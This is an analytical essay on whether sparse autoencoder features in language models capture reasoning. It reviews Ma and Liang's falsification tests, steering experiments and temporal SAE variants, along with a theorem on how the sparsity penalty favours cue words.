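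A general breakdown of the model would produce much the same results. Ranking by total activity favours features that are active almost everywhere, and removing one of these disturbs nearly every token. A model that gets stuck in its chain of thought may never box its answer. The amount of LaTeX per 1,000 tokens also falls when ordinary prose makes a response five times as long. Even the opposite changes in reasoning markers could depend on whether the phrase the model keeps repeating contains "wait".

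Longer texts reuse more words, so the drop in lexical diversity is weaker evidence of empty text than it appears. With feature 28634 suppressed, the output was about 5.5 times as long and its diversity was 37% of normal, which implies roughly twice as many different words as in the normal output. The model probably did repeat itself a great deal, but less than the drop in diversity suggests.

To connect these failures with reasoning, the researchers would need to suppress equally active but unrelated features, such as punctuation features, and compare the effects. They could also suppress feature 4416 only slightly, so that the model still finishes its solutions, and count calculation errors. If the arithmetic stayed correct while "wait" and "let's see" disappeared, the feature would be more closely tied to the style of the chain of thought than to its calculations.

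## Trying to falsify reasoning features

Most of the experiments so far looked for evidence supporting a reasoning label, whereas Ma and Liang looked for evidence against it. They picked features that are more active on reasoning text than on general text, inserted a few trigger words into ordinary passages, and had a language model search for counterexamples to the reasoning label for the remaining features. None of the 248 features that went through this search passed. How broadly the result applies depends on which features they tested and what they counted as reasoning.

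### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma and Liang require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on reasoning text from varied domains and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it stays inactive on text without reasoning that merely contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: it stays stable when a paraphrase changes the tone, vocabulary or presentation but keeps the logical content.

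They made the definition strict on purpose, and by reasoning they mean processes such as logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning.

All three criteria concern a model's input text, which may not match what the model computes. Given "180 divided by 3 is", a model has to calculate or recall 60 to predict the next word, whether the sentence comes from a worked solution or a railway brochure. A feature for that step could therefore correctly activate on text that nobody would call reasoning. This makes the criteria better suited to behaviours such as self-correction than to operations such as division.

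### Choosing candidates by contrast

The researchers took reasoning text from two datasets. s1K-1.1 has 1,000 hard maths problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini, and General Inquiry has about 6,000 questions on science, everyday decisions and philosophy, each with step-by-step reasoning. For comparison they used the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut each text to 64 tokens.

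A feature's score on a text $x$ is its highest activity at any token, $a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t)$. The researchers ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores on reasoning text (R) and other text (NR), measured in standard deviations:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,R} - \bar{a}_i^{\,NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Features became candidates if they ranked in the top 100 and had an AUC of at least 0.6. AUC is the probability that a random reasoning text scores higher than a random text from the Pile.

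Even the best candidates were weak detectors of reasoning. Mean values of $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, a medium to large effect. But when Ma and Liang ranked one Gemma model's features by AUC instead, the top 100 averaged only 0.667, so a reasoning text scored higher than a Pile text about two times in three. The two datasets also produced different lists of candidates. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, but in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates for a given layer did.

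The AUC threshold also makes it hard for a feature for a narrow operation to qualify. Suppose a feature for division never fires on the Pile and fires on a share $p$ of the reasoning texts. If ties count as half, as is usual, its AUC is $0.5 + p/2$, so it must fire on at least a fifth of the reasoning texts to reach 0.6. Few features for a single operation would fire that often in samples of 64 tokens. The method favours what many reasoning texts share, which is more likely to be a way of writing than a calculation.

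The short samples also made features for reflection and backtracking less likely to be selected. Truncating a text normally keeps its beginning, and a reasoning trace usually begins with a restatement of the problem and a plan, while reflection and backtracking come later.

### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, the researchers listed the tokens, token pairs and token triples on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They then compared 500 ordinary passages with 500 passages into which they had inserted a few of these. They used eight insertion methods, including putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, replacing random words with them, and inserting two pairs or one triple. They classified each feature by the largest effect any of the eight methods produced, again measured as Cohen's $d$.

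The table shows the classes for the DeepSeek model, using the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, and the average over the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and dataset.

| Class | Effect of insertion | DeepSeek, s1K | DeepSeek, General Inquiry | Average, 14 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \geq 0.8$ | 46 | 25 | 44 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
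| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 23 | 41 | 26 |

The paper covers 22 configurations: these 14, six with other models, and two with other ways of ranking features. It reports that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to inserted tokens. That range matches the 14 main configurations, but the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%.

The headline range includes weak effects, where insertion raises a feature's average score by as little as 0.2 standard deviations ($d = 0.2$). A feature with a weak effect may still depend mostly on context. The range for the main configurations is 29% to 75% if only medium and large effects are counted. The weak effects are probably real, even though the researchers took the best of eight attempts, because with 500 passages in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero.

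Responses also varied between models. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of candidates were fully token-driven, and about half were context-dependent. Strong dependence on single tokens is therefore not common to all SAEs, but as Ma and Liang point out, a feature that depends less on tokens is not necessarily a reasoning feature.

The paper reports that, in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the candidate features' mean activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, still well below the 144 on reasoning text. Because a few very active features or passages can dominate a mean, these results suggest that the inserted tokens reproduced the overall level of activity better than they reproduced a typical response.

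### The search for counterexamples

Ma and Liang ran a second test on up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the tokens and reasoning samples that activated each feature most. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five non-reasoning texts that contained the pattern, and five paraphrases of the reasoning samples that had activated the feature most.

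The researchers ran these texts through the model under study and measured the feature. If $M$ is its highest activity on the original reasoning samples, the thresholds were:

$$\text{false positive: } a_i(x) > 0.5\,M \qquad\qquad \text{false negative: } a_i(x) < 0.05\,M$$

Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again for up to ten rounds, and the search ended early once it had found three valid counterexamples of each kind. In an earlier version of the paper, Gemini could write any reasoning text that avoided the pattern. Paraphrasing samples that had activated the feature is a better test, since a new text might fail to activate the feature simply because its topic is different.

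These thresholds are lenient because they don't count weak stray activity as a false positive, or a paraphrase that halves a feature's activity as a false negative. But the number of attempts makes the test stricter. A feature that stayed active on 90% of paraphrases would still have about an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50 attempts.

In practice, Gemini rarely needed so many rounds. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 features, and for three quarters of them the search ended within two. By then, at least three of at most ten paraphrases had failed to activate the feature, and at least three of at most ten texts without reasoning had activated it strongly. Those failure rates are too high to be explained by a long search. The search ran all ten rounds for three features, so the evidence about them may be weaker.

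None of the 248 features counted as genuine reasoning features, and Gemini classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Six of the 12 less certain cases were among the 20 features from the DeepSeek model on the maths dataset. None of a further 126 features from the other models and rankings counted as genuine either. Because the lists for the two datasets overlap, these totals may count some features twice.

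### The feature for "First, I need to"

The paper prints the counterexamples for 20 features, including feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. The samples that activate this feature most strongly come from word problems about marbles, cookies and stamps. In the cookie problem, three friends share nine cookies, and the trace begins with the need to identify the right operation. A researcher who saw only these samples might well label the feature "planning a calculation".

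Gemini activated the feature with the text "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." The feature stopped firing when Gemini paraphrased the cookie problem as an instruction to divide nine by three, followed by the answer. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on the "I", with about the same activation, 677, whether the text is about solving a problem or wiping a table.

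The feature is inactive on the paraphrase, which contains the same division and the same result. This is strong evidence that the feature does not represent division or arithmetic in general. The original samples already suggested this, since they involve addition and subtraction as well as division.

The evidence about planning is less clear. Someone who says she first needs to wipe the table is stating a plan, and Ma and Liang list deliberate planning among the processes they call reasoning. The cookie paraphrase removes the announcement of a plan as well as its wording. The stamp paraphrase is more informative because it still explains why subtraction is the right step. To test the planning label properly, Gemini would have needed sentences such as "First, I was late", which share the opening but contain no plan.

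Several of the other printed cases have the same problem. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, someone hiding from guards must reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a knife, which is plainly means-end reasoning. Other counterexamples are much clearer. A feature that fires on traces about breaking a problem into steps also fires on a passage about an editor who circles a sentence in red, apparently because it responds to abstract nouns such as "topic" and "structure".

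Feature 4010 also shows that a "context-dependent" feature can still depend on specific wording. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the feature's activity at "I" cannot depend on the "need to" that follows. The trigger is probably just "First, I", perhaps only at the start of a passage. Insertion could have missed this because it placed triples at random positions. The quarter of candidates that survived insertion therefore includes features for set phrases, so the survival rate overstates how many respond to something more abstract.

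### The steering results are not minimal

In a small additional experiment, Ma and Liang strengthened the top three maths candidates from layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, by twice their maximum activity.

| Condition | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ma and Liang call these changes minimal, but that is true only of feature 578. With feature 1053, the number of correct answers on GPQA Diamond fell from 75 to 27 out of 198, far more than chance variation would explain. In the main text, they more accurately report "minimal changes or degradations".

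However, the size of this drop is weak evidence about reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 50 correct answers. A model that gets only 27 right is probably failing to produce valid answers, for example because it repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. The experiment also has no comparison with a random direction of the same size, which might lower the score just as much.

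Results from three features chosen by Cohen's $d$ are also weak evidence about what steering other features could achieve. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics of activations and outputs, including differences between class averages, do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Ordinary text only shows how a model responds to naturally occurring activations, and steering can push activations outside that range.

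They illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation, correctly predicted the direction of such effects in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for a linear fit to the activations.

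The steering gains that Galichin and colleagues report are thus compatible with these losses. The models and the methods of choosing features also differ. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise treats the two kinds of evidence as answers to separate questions, since steering can change a model's strategy even when tests with cue words and paraphrases cast doubt on the feature's label.

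### Which reasoning features the test left out

Ma and Liang used the SAE from the ReasonScore study, but they chose their own candidate features and did not set out to test the 46 that the study's researchers had checked by hand. Comparing reasoning traces with the Pile picks up anything that distinguishes them from general text, including mathematical vocabulary and first-person narration. The ReasonScore gives a feature for mathematical vocabulary less of an advantage because it rewards activity near reasoning words.

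That reward also leaves little reason to expect the 46 features to resist insertion. It is less clear how they would respond to paraphrase. The uncertainty feature fires on several variants of "I'm not certain", so it seems to tolerate some rewording. It would do better than any of the 248 if it also fired on "there is room for doubt here" and stayed inactive when an actor was "not certain of his lines".

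### When the cue word is itself a signal

Inserting a cue word may also change the model's internal state. "Wait" in the middle of a passage makes a correction more likely to follow, so a feature that predicts a correction should fire even if none comes. Such a feature is spurious by the second criterion, but it might accurately reflect the model's state.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives some support to this possibility. The paper compared the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, on MATH-500 when its answers began with 20 different openings. With the most effective openings, the model's activations on the text that followed became more similar to its activations on reasoning traces from the training data. Even an opening as uninformative as a full stop and a line break could act as a cue. However, the model wrote its own continuation in that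 experiment, while Ma and Liang inserted tokens into finished passages and left the rest of the text unchanged.

The two explanations predict different activity after the inserted word. A word detector should stop activating at the next token or soon after, while a feature for an expected correction should stay active for a while and fade once the passage continues with no sign of a correction. Taking the maximum over 64 tokens hides this difference because a single spike and a sustained response can get the same score.

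Feature 4010 would be hard to defend this way. It seems to activate only on one pronoun in a fixed phrase, and it does not activate on paraphrased solutions to the same problems. The defence is more plausible for features that respond to a range of cue words and stay active between them.

### Would a feature for an entity pass?

The researchers did not run the same tests on widely accepted features, such as those for places or people, so it is unclear how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. The labels of ordinary features have problems too. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, an earlier paper that Ma wrote with Pfrommer and Sojoudi, starts from the finding that automatic explanations of SAE features tend to be too broad. It uses closely related negative sentences to falsify them.

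The insertion test has to be changed for entities. Inserting "therefore" into a text doesn't add a deduction, but inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe does add a mention of the bridge, so the bridge feature should fire. A matching test would use parts of the name in other senses, such as "golden syrup" and "garden gate", which the feature should not fire on.

Paraphrase, by contrast, is a harder test for reasoning features than for entity features. A normal paraphrase of a sentence about San Francisco keeps the words "San Francisco", so an entity feature can stay active by responding to the name alone. Self-correction has no such fixed name, and a model can divide 180 by 3 without writing "divide". For an equally hard test of entity features, Gemini would have to replace the name with a description, such as "the Californian city at the northern tip of its peninsula", and some of the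 features might well fail.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) comes close to the easier version of this test. It studies features for personal names in sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object, and it replaces the places and objects while keeping the names. The effects of removing single features held up on average, though they grew slightly for names such as Jane and Tom and weakened for Adam and Sid. The features were therefore reasonably robust to a change of surroundings, but the paper did not test them without the names.

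Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provide a broader baseline in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features they examined scored high on interpretability. Only 82 of these (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. Human raters reviewed a sample of the new passages that had not activated the feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from real examples, so the failures were mostly due to the features, not the passages.

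Most interpretable features therefore recognise text similar to their examples, while most of the reasoning candidates failed to activate on at least three of ten paraphrases. The gap is suggestive, but the tests differ in difficulty. The language model in the sensitivity study could reuse the original words, and its new passages for a watermelon feature all mention watermelon, whereas Gemini was told to change the vocabulary. Tian and colleagues also excluded features that were rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of features at this dictionary size.

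Even when no word names what a feature represents, the feature need not depend on particular words. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a feature in a medical model for images and text that appears to track how formal a question is. Its activation was 280 to 386 on formal phrasings such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and below 50 on casual ones such as "Does this show a big heart?" To separate formality from vocabulary, the researchers also tested casual questions that contained the word "evidence", which could leave the feature low, and formal questions without the word, which activated it strongly. A reasoning feature could in principle pass the same kind of test. But formality is still a property of wording, so this example doesn't show that a feature can stay active through a complete change of style.

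### Mixed and distributed features

Ma and Liang limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by contrast and then label with one meaning. They do not rule out a feature that responds both to a cue phrase and to some aspect of reasoning. The search for counterexamples would reject such a feature because it would fire on the phrase alone. But the feature could still be informative if it fired more strongly when the phrase introduced a real correction. Measuring that difference would require pairs of passages that share a cue phrase, where only one passage in each pair contains a correction. Researchers would then compare how strongly the feature fires on each passage, instead of giving the feature a pass or fail.

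They also leave open the possibility that information about reasoning is spread over many features, or that the model encodes it nonlinearly, so that no single direction captures it. If a dictionary splits self-correction between several features according to the opening word, each would fail the paraphrase test, while all of them together might pass. Something similar can happen with ordinary subjects. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work on feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics does not fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific feature fires instead.

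To test this, a researcher could train a simple classifier on all the feature activities together and test it on the same insertions and paraphrases. If it recognised reworded corrections and ignored stray cue words, the dictionary would contain the information even though no single feature did. The unit of training may also matter. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on passages recognised 66% of backtracking passages without their cue words, while dictionaries trained on tokens recognised under 5%. Ma and Liang suspect that the sparsity penalty makes a dictionary keep a stable cue and discard the more varied activity that accompanies it, and they offer a theorem on why this would happen.

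## The argument that token-level training favours words and topics

Ma and Liang's theorem supplies one step in a broader argument about why SAEs might miss reasoning. According to this argument, training on single tokens fills a dictionary with words and topics and leaves operations without entries of their own. It has four premises:

- The loss scores every token separately.
- Word identity and subject matter explain much of the variation between tokens, so they win dictionary entries.
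- The sparsity penalty suppresses content that spreads over many directions.
- An operation has no stable direction at a single token.

The loss formula shows that training scores each token separately, and a proof supports the claim about sparsity under certain assumptions. Researchers have also measured how closely dictionaries follow words and topics. But the argument supports a conclusion about reasoning operations only with a premise like Ma and Liang's assumption that reasoning has no stable direction apart from its cue words.

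### A loss that ignores word order

An SAE's loss adds up one reconstruction error and one penalty per token. If someone shuffled all the activations in the training set, the total loss of any given dictionary would stay the same. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this in terms of probability. They show that minimising such a loss amounts to finding the most probable feature values under the prior

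$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ lists the feature values at token $t$, and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. The prior has one factor per token, so it treats the features active at one token as independent of those active at the next.

Activations at different tokens in a text are strongly related. Lubana and colleagues measured two language models on ordinary text and found that up to about 80% of the variance of a token's activation lay in directions already covered by the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens. Activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text, whereas under the sparse autoencoder's prior about the same number of features is enough at every position. If that growth continues through a long chain of thought, a fixed number of features per token would be least adequate near the end, where the model has the most earlier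 work to keep track of.

Data can outweigh a prior, though. Attention carries information from earlier text into each activation. If every token's activation contains information about the subject of a passage, an SAE lowers its error by representing the subject at every token, even though the loss does not depend on which tokens are neighbours.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found lasting content of this kind in ordinary SAEs. After a feature fired, later activations continued to point along its direction more than usual. The effect faded more slowly in continuous documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents. Scoring each token separately therefore doesn't exclude lasting content, though it gives such content no advantage. A bias towards words has to come from what the activations contain.

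### How much of an activation depends on the current word

Lubana and colleagues separated the contribution of context from that of the current token using Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and then describes the rest with sparse features. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the predictable part made up 74–80% of the size of the reconstruction but explained only 11–17% of the variance. The remainder, which they call the novel part, explained 64–66%.

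Context therefore contributes a large component that changes little from one token to the next, while most of the change comes with the new token. This supports the premise about words, because an SAE's fixed offset can account for whatever is the same everywhere, leaving the features to describe what varies. The subject of a text differs between documents, so the offset can't account for it, and the SAE can still learn features for topics.

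Lubana and colleagues also split the activations into a slowly changing half and a rapidly changing half and compared each with the codes of ordinary SAEs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the SAE codes scored 0.54 with the fast half and 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half. Their own method's codes for the novel part, which are designed to leave out the slow signal, scored 0.75 with the fast half and 0.19 with the slow half. Ordinary SAEs therefore retain noticeably more of the slow signal than these codes do, so the researchers overstate the difference when they conclude that standard SAEs resemble only the fast part.

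When they clustered ordinary SAE codes from a short story, the clusters gathered related words from different parts of the story, and occurrences of "and" lay close together whatever was happening at that point. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-160m, another small open model. They took the last 20 tokens of exam questions on many subjects and plotted the codes so that similar ones lay close together. The codes of an ordinary SAE formed clear clusters by part of speech, but only weak ones by subject or by question. (The SAE was of the Matryoshka type, which trains a small dictionary inside a larger one.)

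Clusters by part of speech could mean that a dictionary represents grammar, or individual words that happen to be nouns or verbs. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, examined this in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B. For each of 17 grammatical tags, they trained a classifier on the features and ranked them by how strongly they indicated the tag. They then counted how many of the top features it took for 95% of the tag's words to activate at least one.

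The 17 lists contained 498 features, or 0.4% of the dictionary. A classifier that used only these was about as accurate as one that used every feature (87–89%). Only 12% of the features were on more than one list, but a feature on a single list could still respond to words with other tags, and the group for one tag often did. The verb group, for example, overlapped with nouns in pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink". Classes such as determiners needed few features, which the researchers attribute mainly to their small number of word forms. In a control, they gave every word a random tag, and a classifier still learned these tags with 54% accuracy. The features therefore carry information about grammar, but much of it comes through particular words.

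Counting all of a dictionary's features by type would test the premise most directly. Bondielli and colleagues selected the 498 features for predicting grammar and left the other 130,000 or so unclassified. Hu and colleagues sorted features by type, but those were transcoder features capturing what reasoning training had changed. Neither study gives the proportions of words, topics and operations in an ordinary SAE.

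Even a full count of each type of feature would not show how much that type affects the model's output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70m, the features that mark plural nouns outnumber those that affect the form of the verb when the researchers alter them.

### Why topics are a separate case

The clusters in Pythia-160m suggest that ordinary SAEs favour words and represent topics rather poorly, although critics often mention the two together. The sparsity penalty may be one reason. A feature for immunology can reduce the error at every token of a medical passage, but it also adds to the penalty at every token or, under a TopK rule, takes up one of the few active features allowed. A feature for the word "antibody" does this only where the word occurs. A topic should therefore get its own feature only if that feature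 explains enough of the activation at each token, as the immunology feature evidently did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Bhalla and colleagues changed the loss to favour topics. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features as high-level features and trains them to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can, while the remaining 80% help with what is left. An additional term encourages the high-level features to stay similar from one token to the next. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level feature values at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the main part of this term is

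$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

The term is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those of tokens in the other $N-1$ texts. The comparison with other texts matters because features with the same values everywhere would be perfectly smooth but useless.

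The high-level features then clustered clearly by subject and by question, while the low-level ones clustered by part of speech. Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate clusters, but classifiers trained on the features confirmed the pattern. The Temporal SAE also reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 94% of the variance in Pythia-160m compared with 95%. The activations therefore contained information about topics, and training with a different loss brought it out in the features.

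This remedy might make operations harder to find. In the passage about the train, dividing 180 by 3 may take only a token or two. If a high-level feature were active only for that step, its activation would differ from those on the tokens before and after, and the smoothness term would penalise it. The low-level features can represent brief events, but they cluster by part of speech.

In one variation, Bhalla and colleagues matched each token with a random earlier one, up to 24 tokens back, instead of the one just before it. The score for identifying the question rose by 0.11, but the score for part of speech fell by 0.10. Features that must agree over a longer stretch seem to capture less of what happens at a single token. The researchers tested subjects, questions and parts of speech, so the effect on reasoning operations is an inference.

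Luo and colleagues avoided deciding in advance which features should last. Their Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state $s_j$ that combines its previous value with the feature's current activity $f_j$:

$$s_j(t) = \rho_j\, s_j(t-1) + (1-\rho_j)\, f_j(t)$$

The SAE reconstructs the activation from these states and learns a separate $\rho_j$ for each feature. At $\rho_j = 0.9$, a single burst of activity fades to about half in seven tokens, and at $\rho_j = 0$ it disappears immediately. Although training allowed features to last, most learned short timescales and so track short-lived content. Only a few learned long timescales. The slowest features predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as features selected using subject labels, so a small group is enough to track the topic.

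The fast features fired more often than expected at nouns, and the slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. This suggests that positions such as the line breaks between reasoning steps, where RISE and SEAL read activations, may hold more information about the preceding text than most words do. But it doesn't show whether that information concerns the reasoning or just the subject. Luo and colleagues also report that the Temporal SAE's high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted, so assigning features a role before training may work less well than the plots suggest.

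*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies a Temporal SAE to reasoning text and tracks its features as models train on maths problems with checkable answers. Easy problems mainly strengthened features that the paper associates with direct answers and basic computation, while problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. If these labels are right, smooth features can still capture some computation. But a feature that stays active over a stretch of text is more likely to mark a passage of calculation than a single operation within it, such as one division.

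### What the sparsity penalty removes

Ma and Liang's theorem isolates the effect of the sparsity penalty. They model the activation during a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The fixed direction $v_1$ represents a cue such as "wait", and $a$ sets its strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and $b$ sets its strength. The coordinates of $g$ are random and normally distributed along $k-1$ other directions, which are orthogonal to each other and to $v_1$. The average squared length of $g$ is 1 for any $k$.

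The model also includes an SAE whose dictionary has one entry for each of the $k$ directions. Without a penalty, this dictionary could rebuild $h$ exactly, so any loss of information comes from the penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, the best code treats each coordinate separately, moving it towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and setting it to zero if it is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

If $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25, and a cue of strength 1 keeps a coefficient of 0.75. A varied part with $b = 1$ is just as strong as the cue overall. But if it spreads over 64 directions, a typical coordinate is only about 0.125, and the penalty sets around 95% of the coordinates to zero. For the average squared length of what survives, which Ma and Liang call the recovered energy, they prove the upper limit

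$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert^2\big] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

$z_{2:k}$ contains the coefficients of the varied part, $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $u$ is the threshold measured in standard deviations. The table gives the share of energy that survives for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. The last column gives the exact average under the same assumptions, which is lower than the theorem's limit.

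| Directions in the varied part | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Upper limit from the theorem | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Over 100% | 42% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The cue keeps 56% of its energy in every row, since $0.75^2$ is 0.56. The large difference between the cue and the varied part depends only on the number of directions, and $v_1$ need not represent a word. If every division added the same vector of length 1 to the activation, division would also keep a coefficient of 0.75. If a model represented a person differently each time, with no constant direction for the name, the penalty would remove that representation just as it removes $g$.

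Another assumption of the model is that $g$ averages to zero, which means that pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. Anything else they shared would form a stable direction and would survive if its strength exceeded 0.25. The theorem therefore describes what happens if reasoning lacks a stable direction, without showing that it does. The result also depends on the strength of the varied part. If it were four times as strong, 42% of its energy would survive in 64 directions instead of 1.2%.

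A real dictionary also usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, which could help operations get entries of their own. The extra entries let it learn combinations of directions that occur often. In the toy example with the activation (3, 4), the entry (0.6, 0.8) replaced two others and lowered the penalty. Actual divisions might produce such recurring combinations, though random coordinates never do. Division could then gain several narrow entries, perhaps one for dividing by small numbers and another for fractions, and each might look like a feature for a phrase or a kind of notation.

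Lubana and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs with a fixed number of active features. If that number is no larger than the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE must sometimes use different sets of features for neighbouring activations. Content spread over many directions may therefore be divided among many features instead of disappearing.

Ma and Liang's version of the theorem for TopK is far weaker. If $K$ is the number of features kept, the surviving share of the varied part is at most

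$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\log(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

Bhalla and Luo's SAEs kept about 20 features per token. With $K = 20$ and 256 directions, the limit is 113%, which rules nothing out. Calculating the average directly, with one of the 20 places going to the cue, gives a little over a third. This differs from the extreme figures in the table mainly because a penalty can leave nearly all features inactive, while TopK always fills its places. Other content in a real activation could take some of those places, so an actual SAE might keep less. Even so, the table's extreme figures apply only to SAEs that use a penalty of this form.

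Zhang and colleagues prove for RISE that an SAE recovers the true directions, but they assume that only a few directions are active at once, so their theorem doesn't contradict this result. Ma and Liang say that their model is intentionally simple and meant to motivate their experiments. It explains how a dictionary could learn a feature for "wait" rather than for the reasoning that follows it, provided that this reasoning has no stable direction.

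### Does an operation have a stable direction?

The activations for an operation probably vary from one use to the next. Dividing 180 by 3 involves different numbers from dividing 84 by 7, so the parts of the activation that represent those numbers should differ. The model may also spread the computation over several layers and positions, so no single activation would contain all of it.

But none of this rules out a constant component that marks which operation is being performed. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector are both single directions, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a penalty to remove them. Information about which operation to apply may therefore fit easily into one dictionary entry, even if the numbers take up many others.

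Researchers could measure this for division by recording the activation just before the result appears in hundreds of divisions with varied numbers and wording. They could then do the same for multiplications with similar wording and the same results. The difference between the two averages would estimate the strength of a stable direction for division, $a$ in the theorem's notation. The spread around each average would estimate $b$ and the number of directions. If $a$ were clearly larger than half the penalty weight, the premise would fail for division.

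Lubana and colleagues tested something similar to an operation, the revision of a first reading. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, so a reader who first takes "the old man" as the subject has to revise that reading. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous ones, such as "The sailors man the boat". Clusters of ordinary SAE codes matched the misleading reading, and the similarity between the codes for subject and verb differed greatly between the two types of sentence. The predictable codes from the researchers' own method matched the correct reading, and the similarity hardly differed between the types.

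The experiment is good evidence that ordinary codes depend on the current word, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has no feature for the corrected reading. Replacing "old" with "sailors" changes a word, so any code that responds to words will change too. Codes computed from context will tend to be similar at neighbouring tokens, whatever the grammar.

A stable direction can also represent something that fits neither side of the dispute. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which Ma and Liang mention, concerns directions for whether a model is familiar with an entity. These directions can affect whether the model declines to answer or makes up facts. A name triggers them, but they represent the state of the model's own knowledge, so they combine an entity with a form of uncertainty. A single direction can represent familiarity because it is close to a yes-or-no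 property.

This case weakens the inference that a feature represents only names because it fires on them. A researcher could test this by replacing one unfamiliar name with another, which should leave a familiarity feature active, and then with a famous name, which should change its activity. Such a feature might also respond to uncertainty before the model has written any word of doubt, unlike the features that Galichin and colleagues found near "maybe" and "wait". But it would represent the outcome of recognising a name, not the process, so it isn't evidence of a feature for an operation.

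### Where the bias comes from

Some of the apparent preference for words may come from how researchers label features. Luo and colleagues scored automatic labels for their features, and those for fast features scored 0.93 in Pythia-160m and 0.89 in Gemma-2-2B, while those for slow features scored 0.84 and 0.79. A short description such as "words containing this group of letters" is easy to check at a single token. A feature for a broad subject is active across a passage, and its strongest examples may not show what they have in common. Researchers who showcase the features with the highest-scoring labels will therefore show too many word features.

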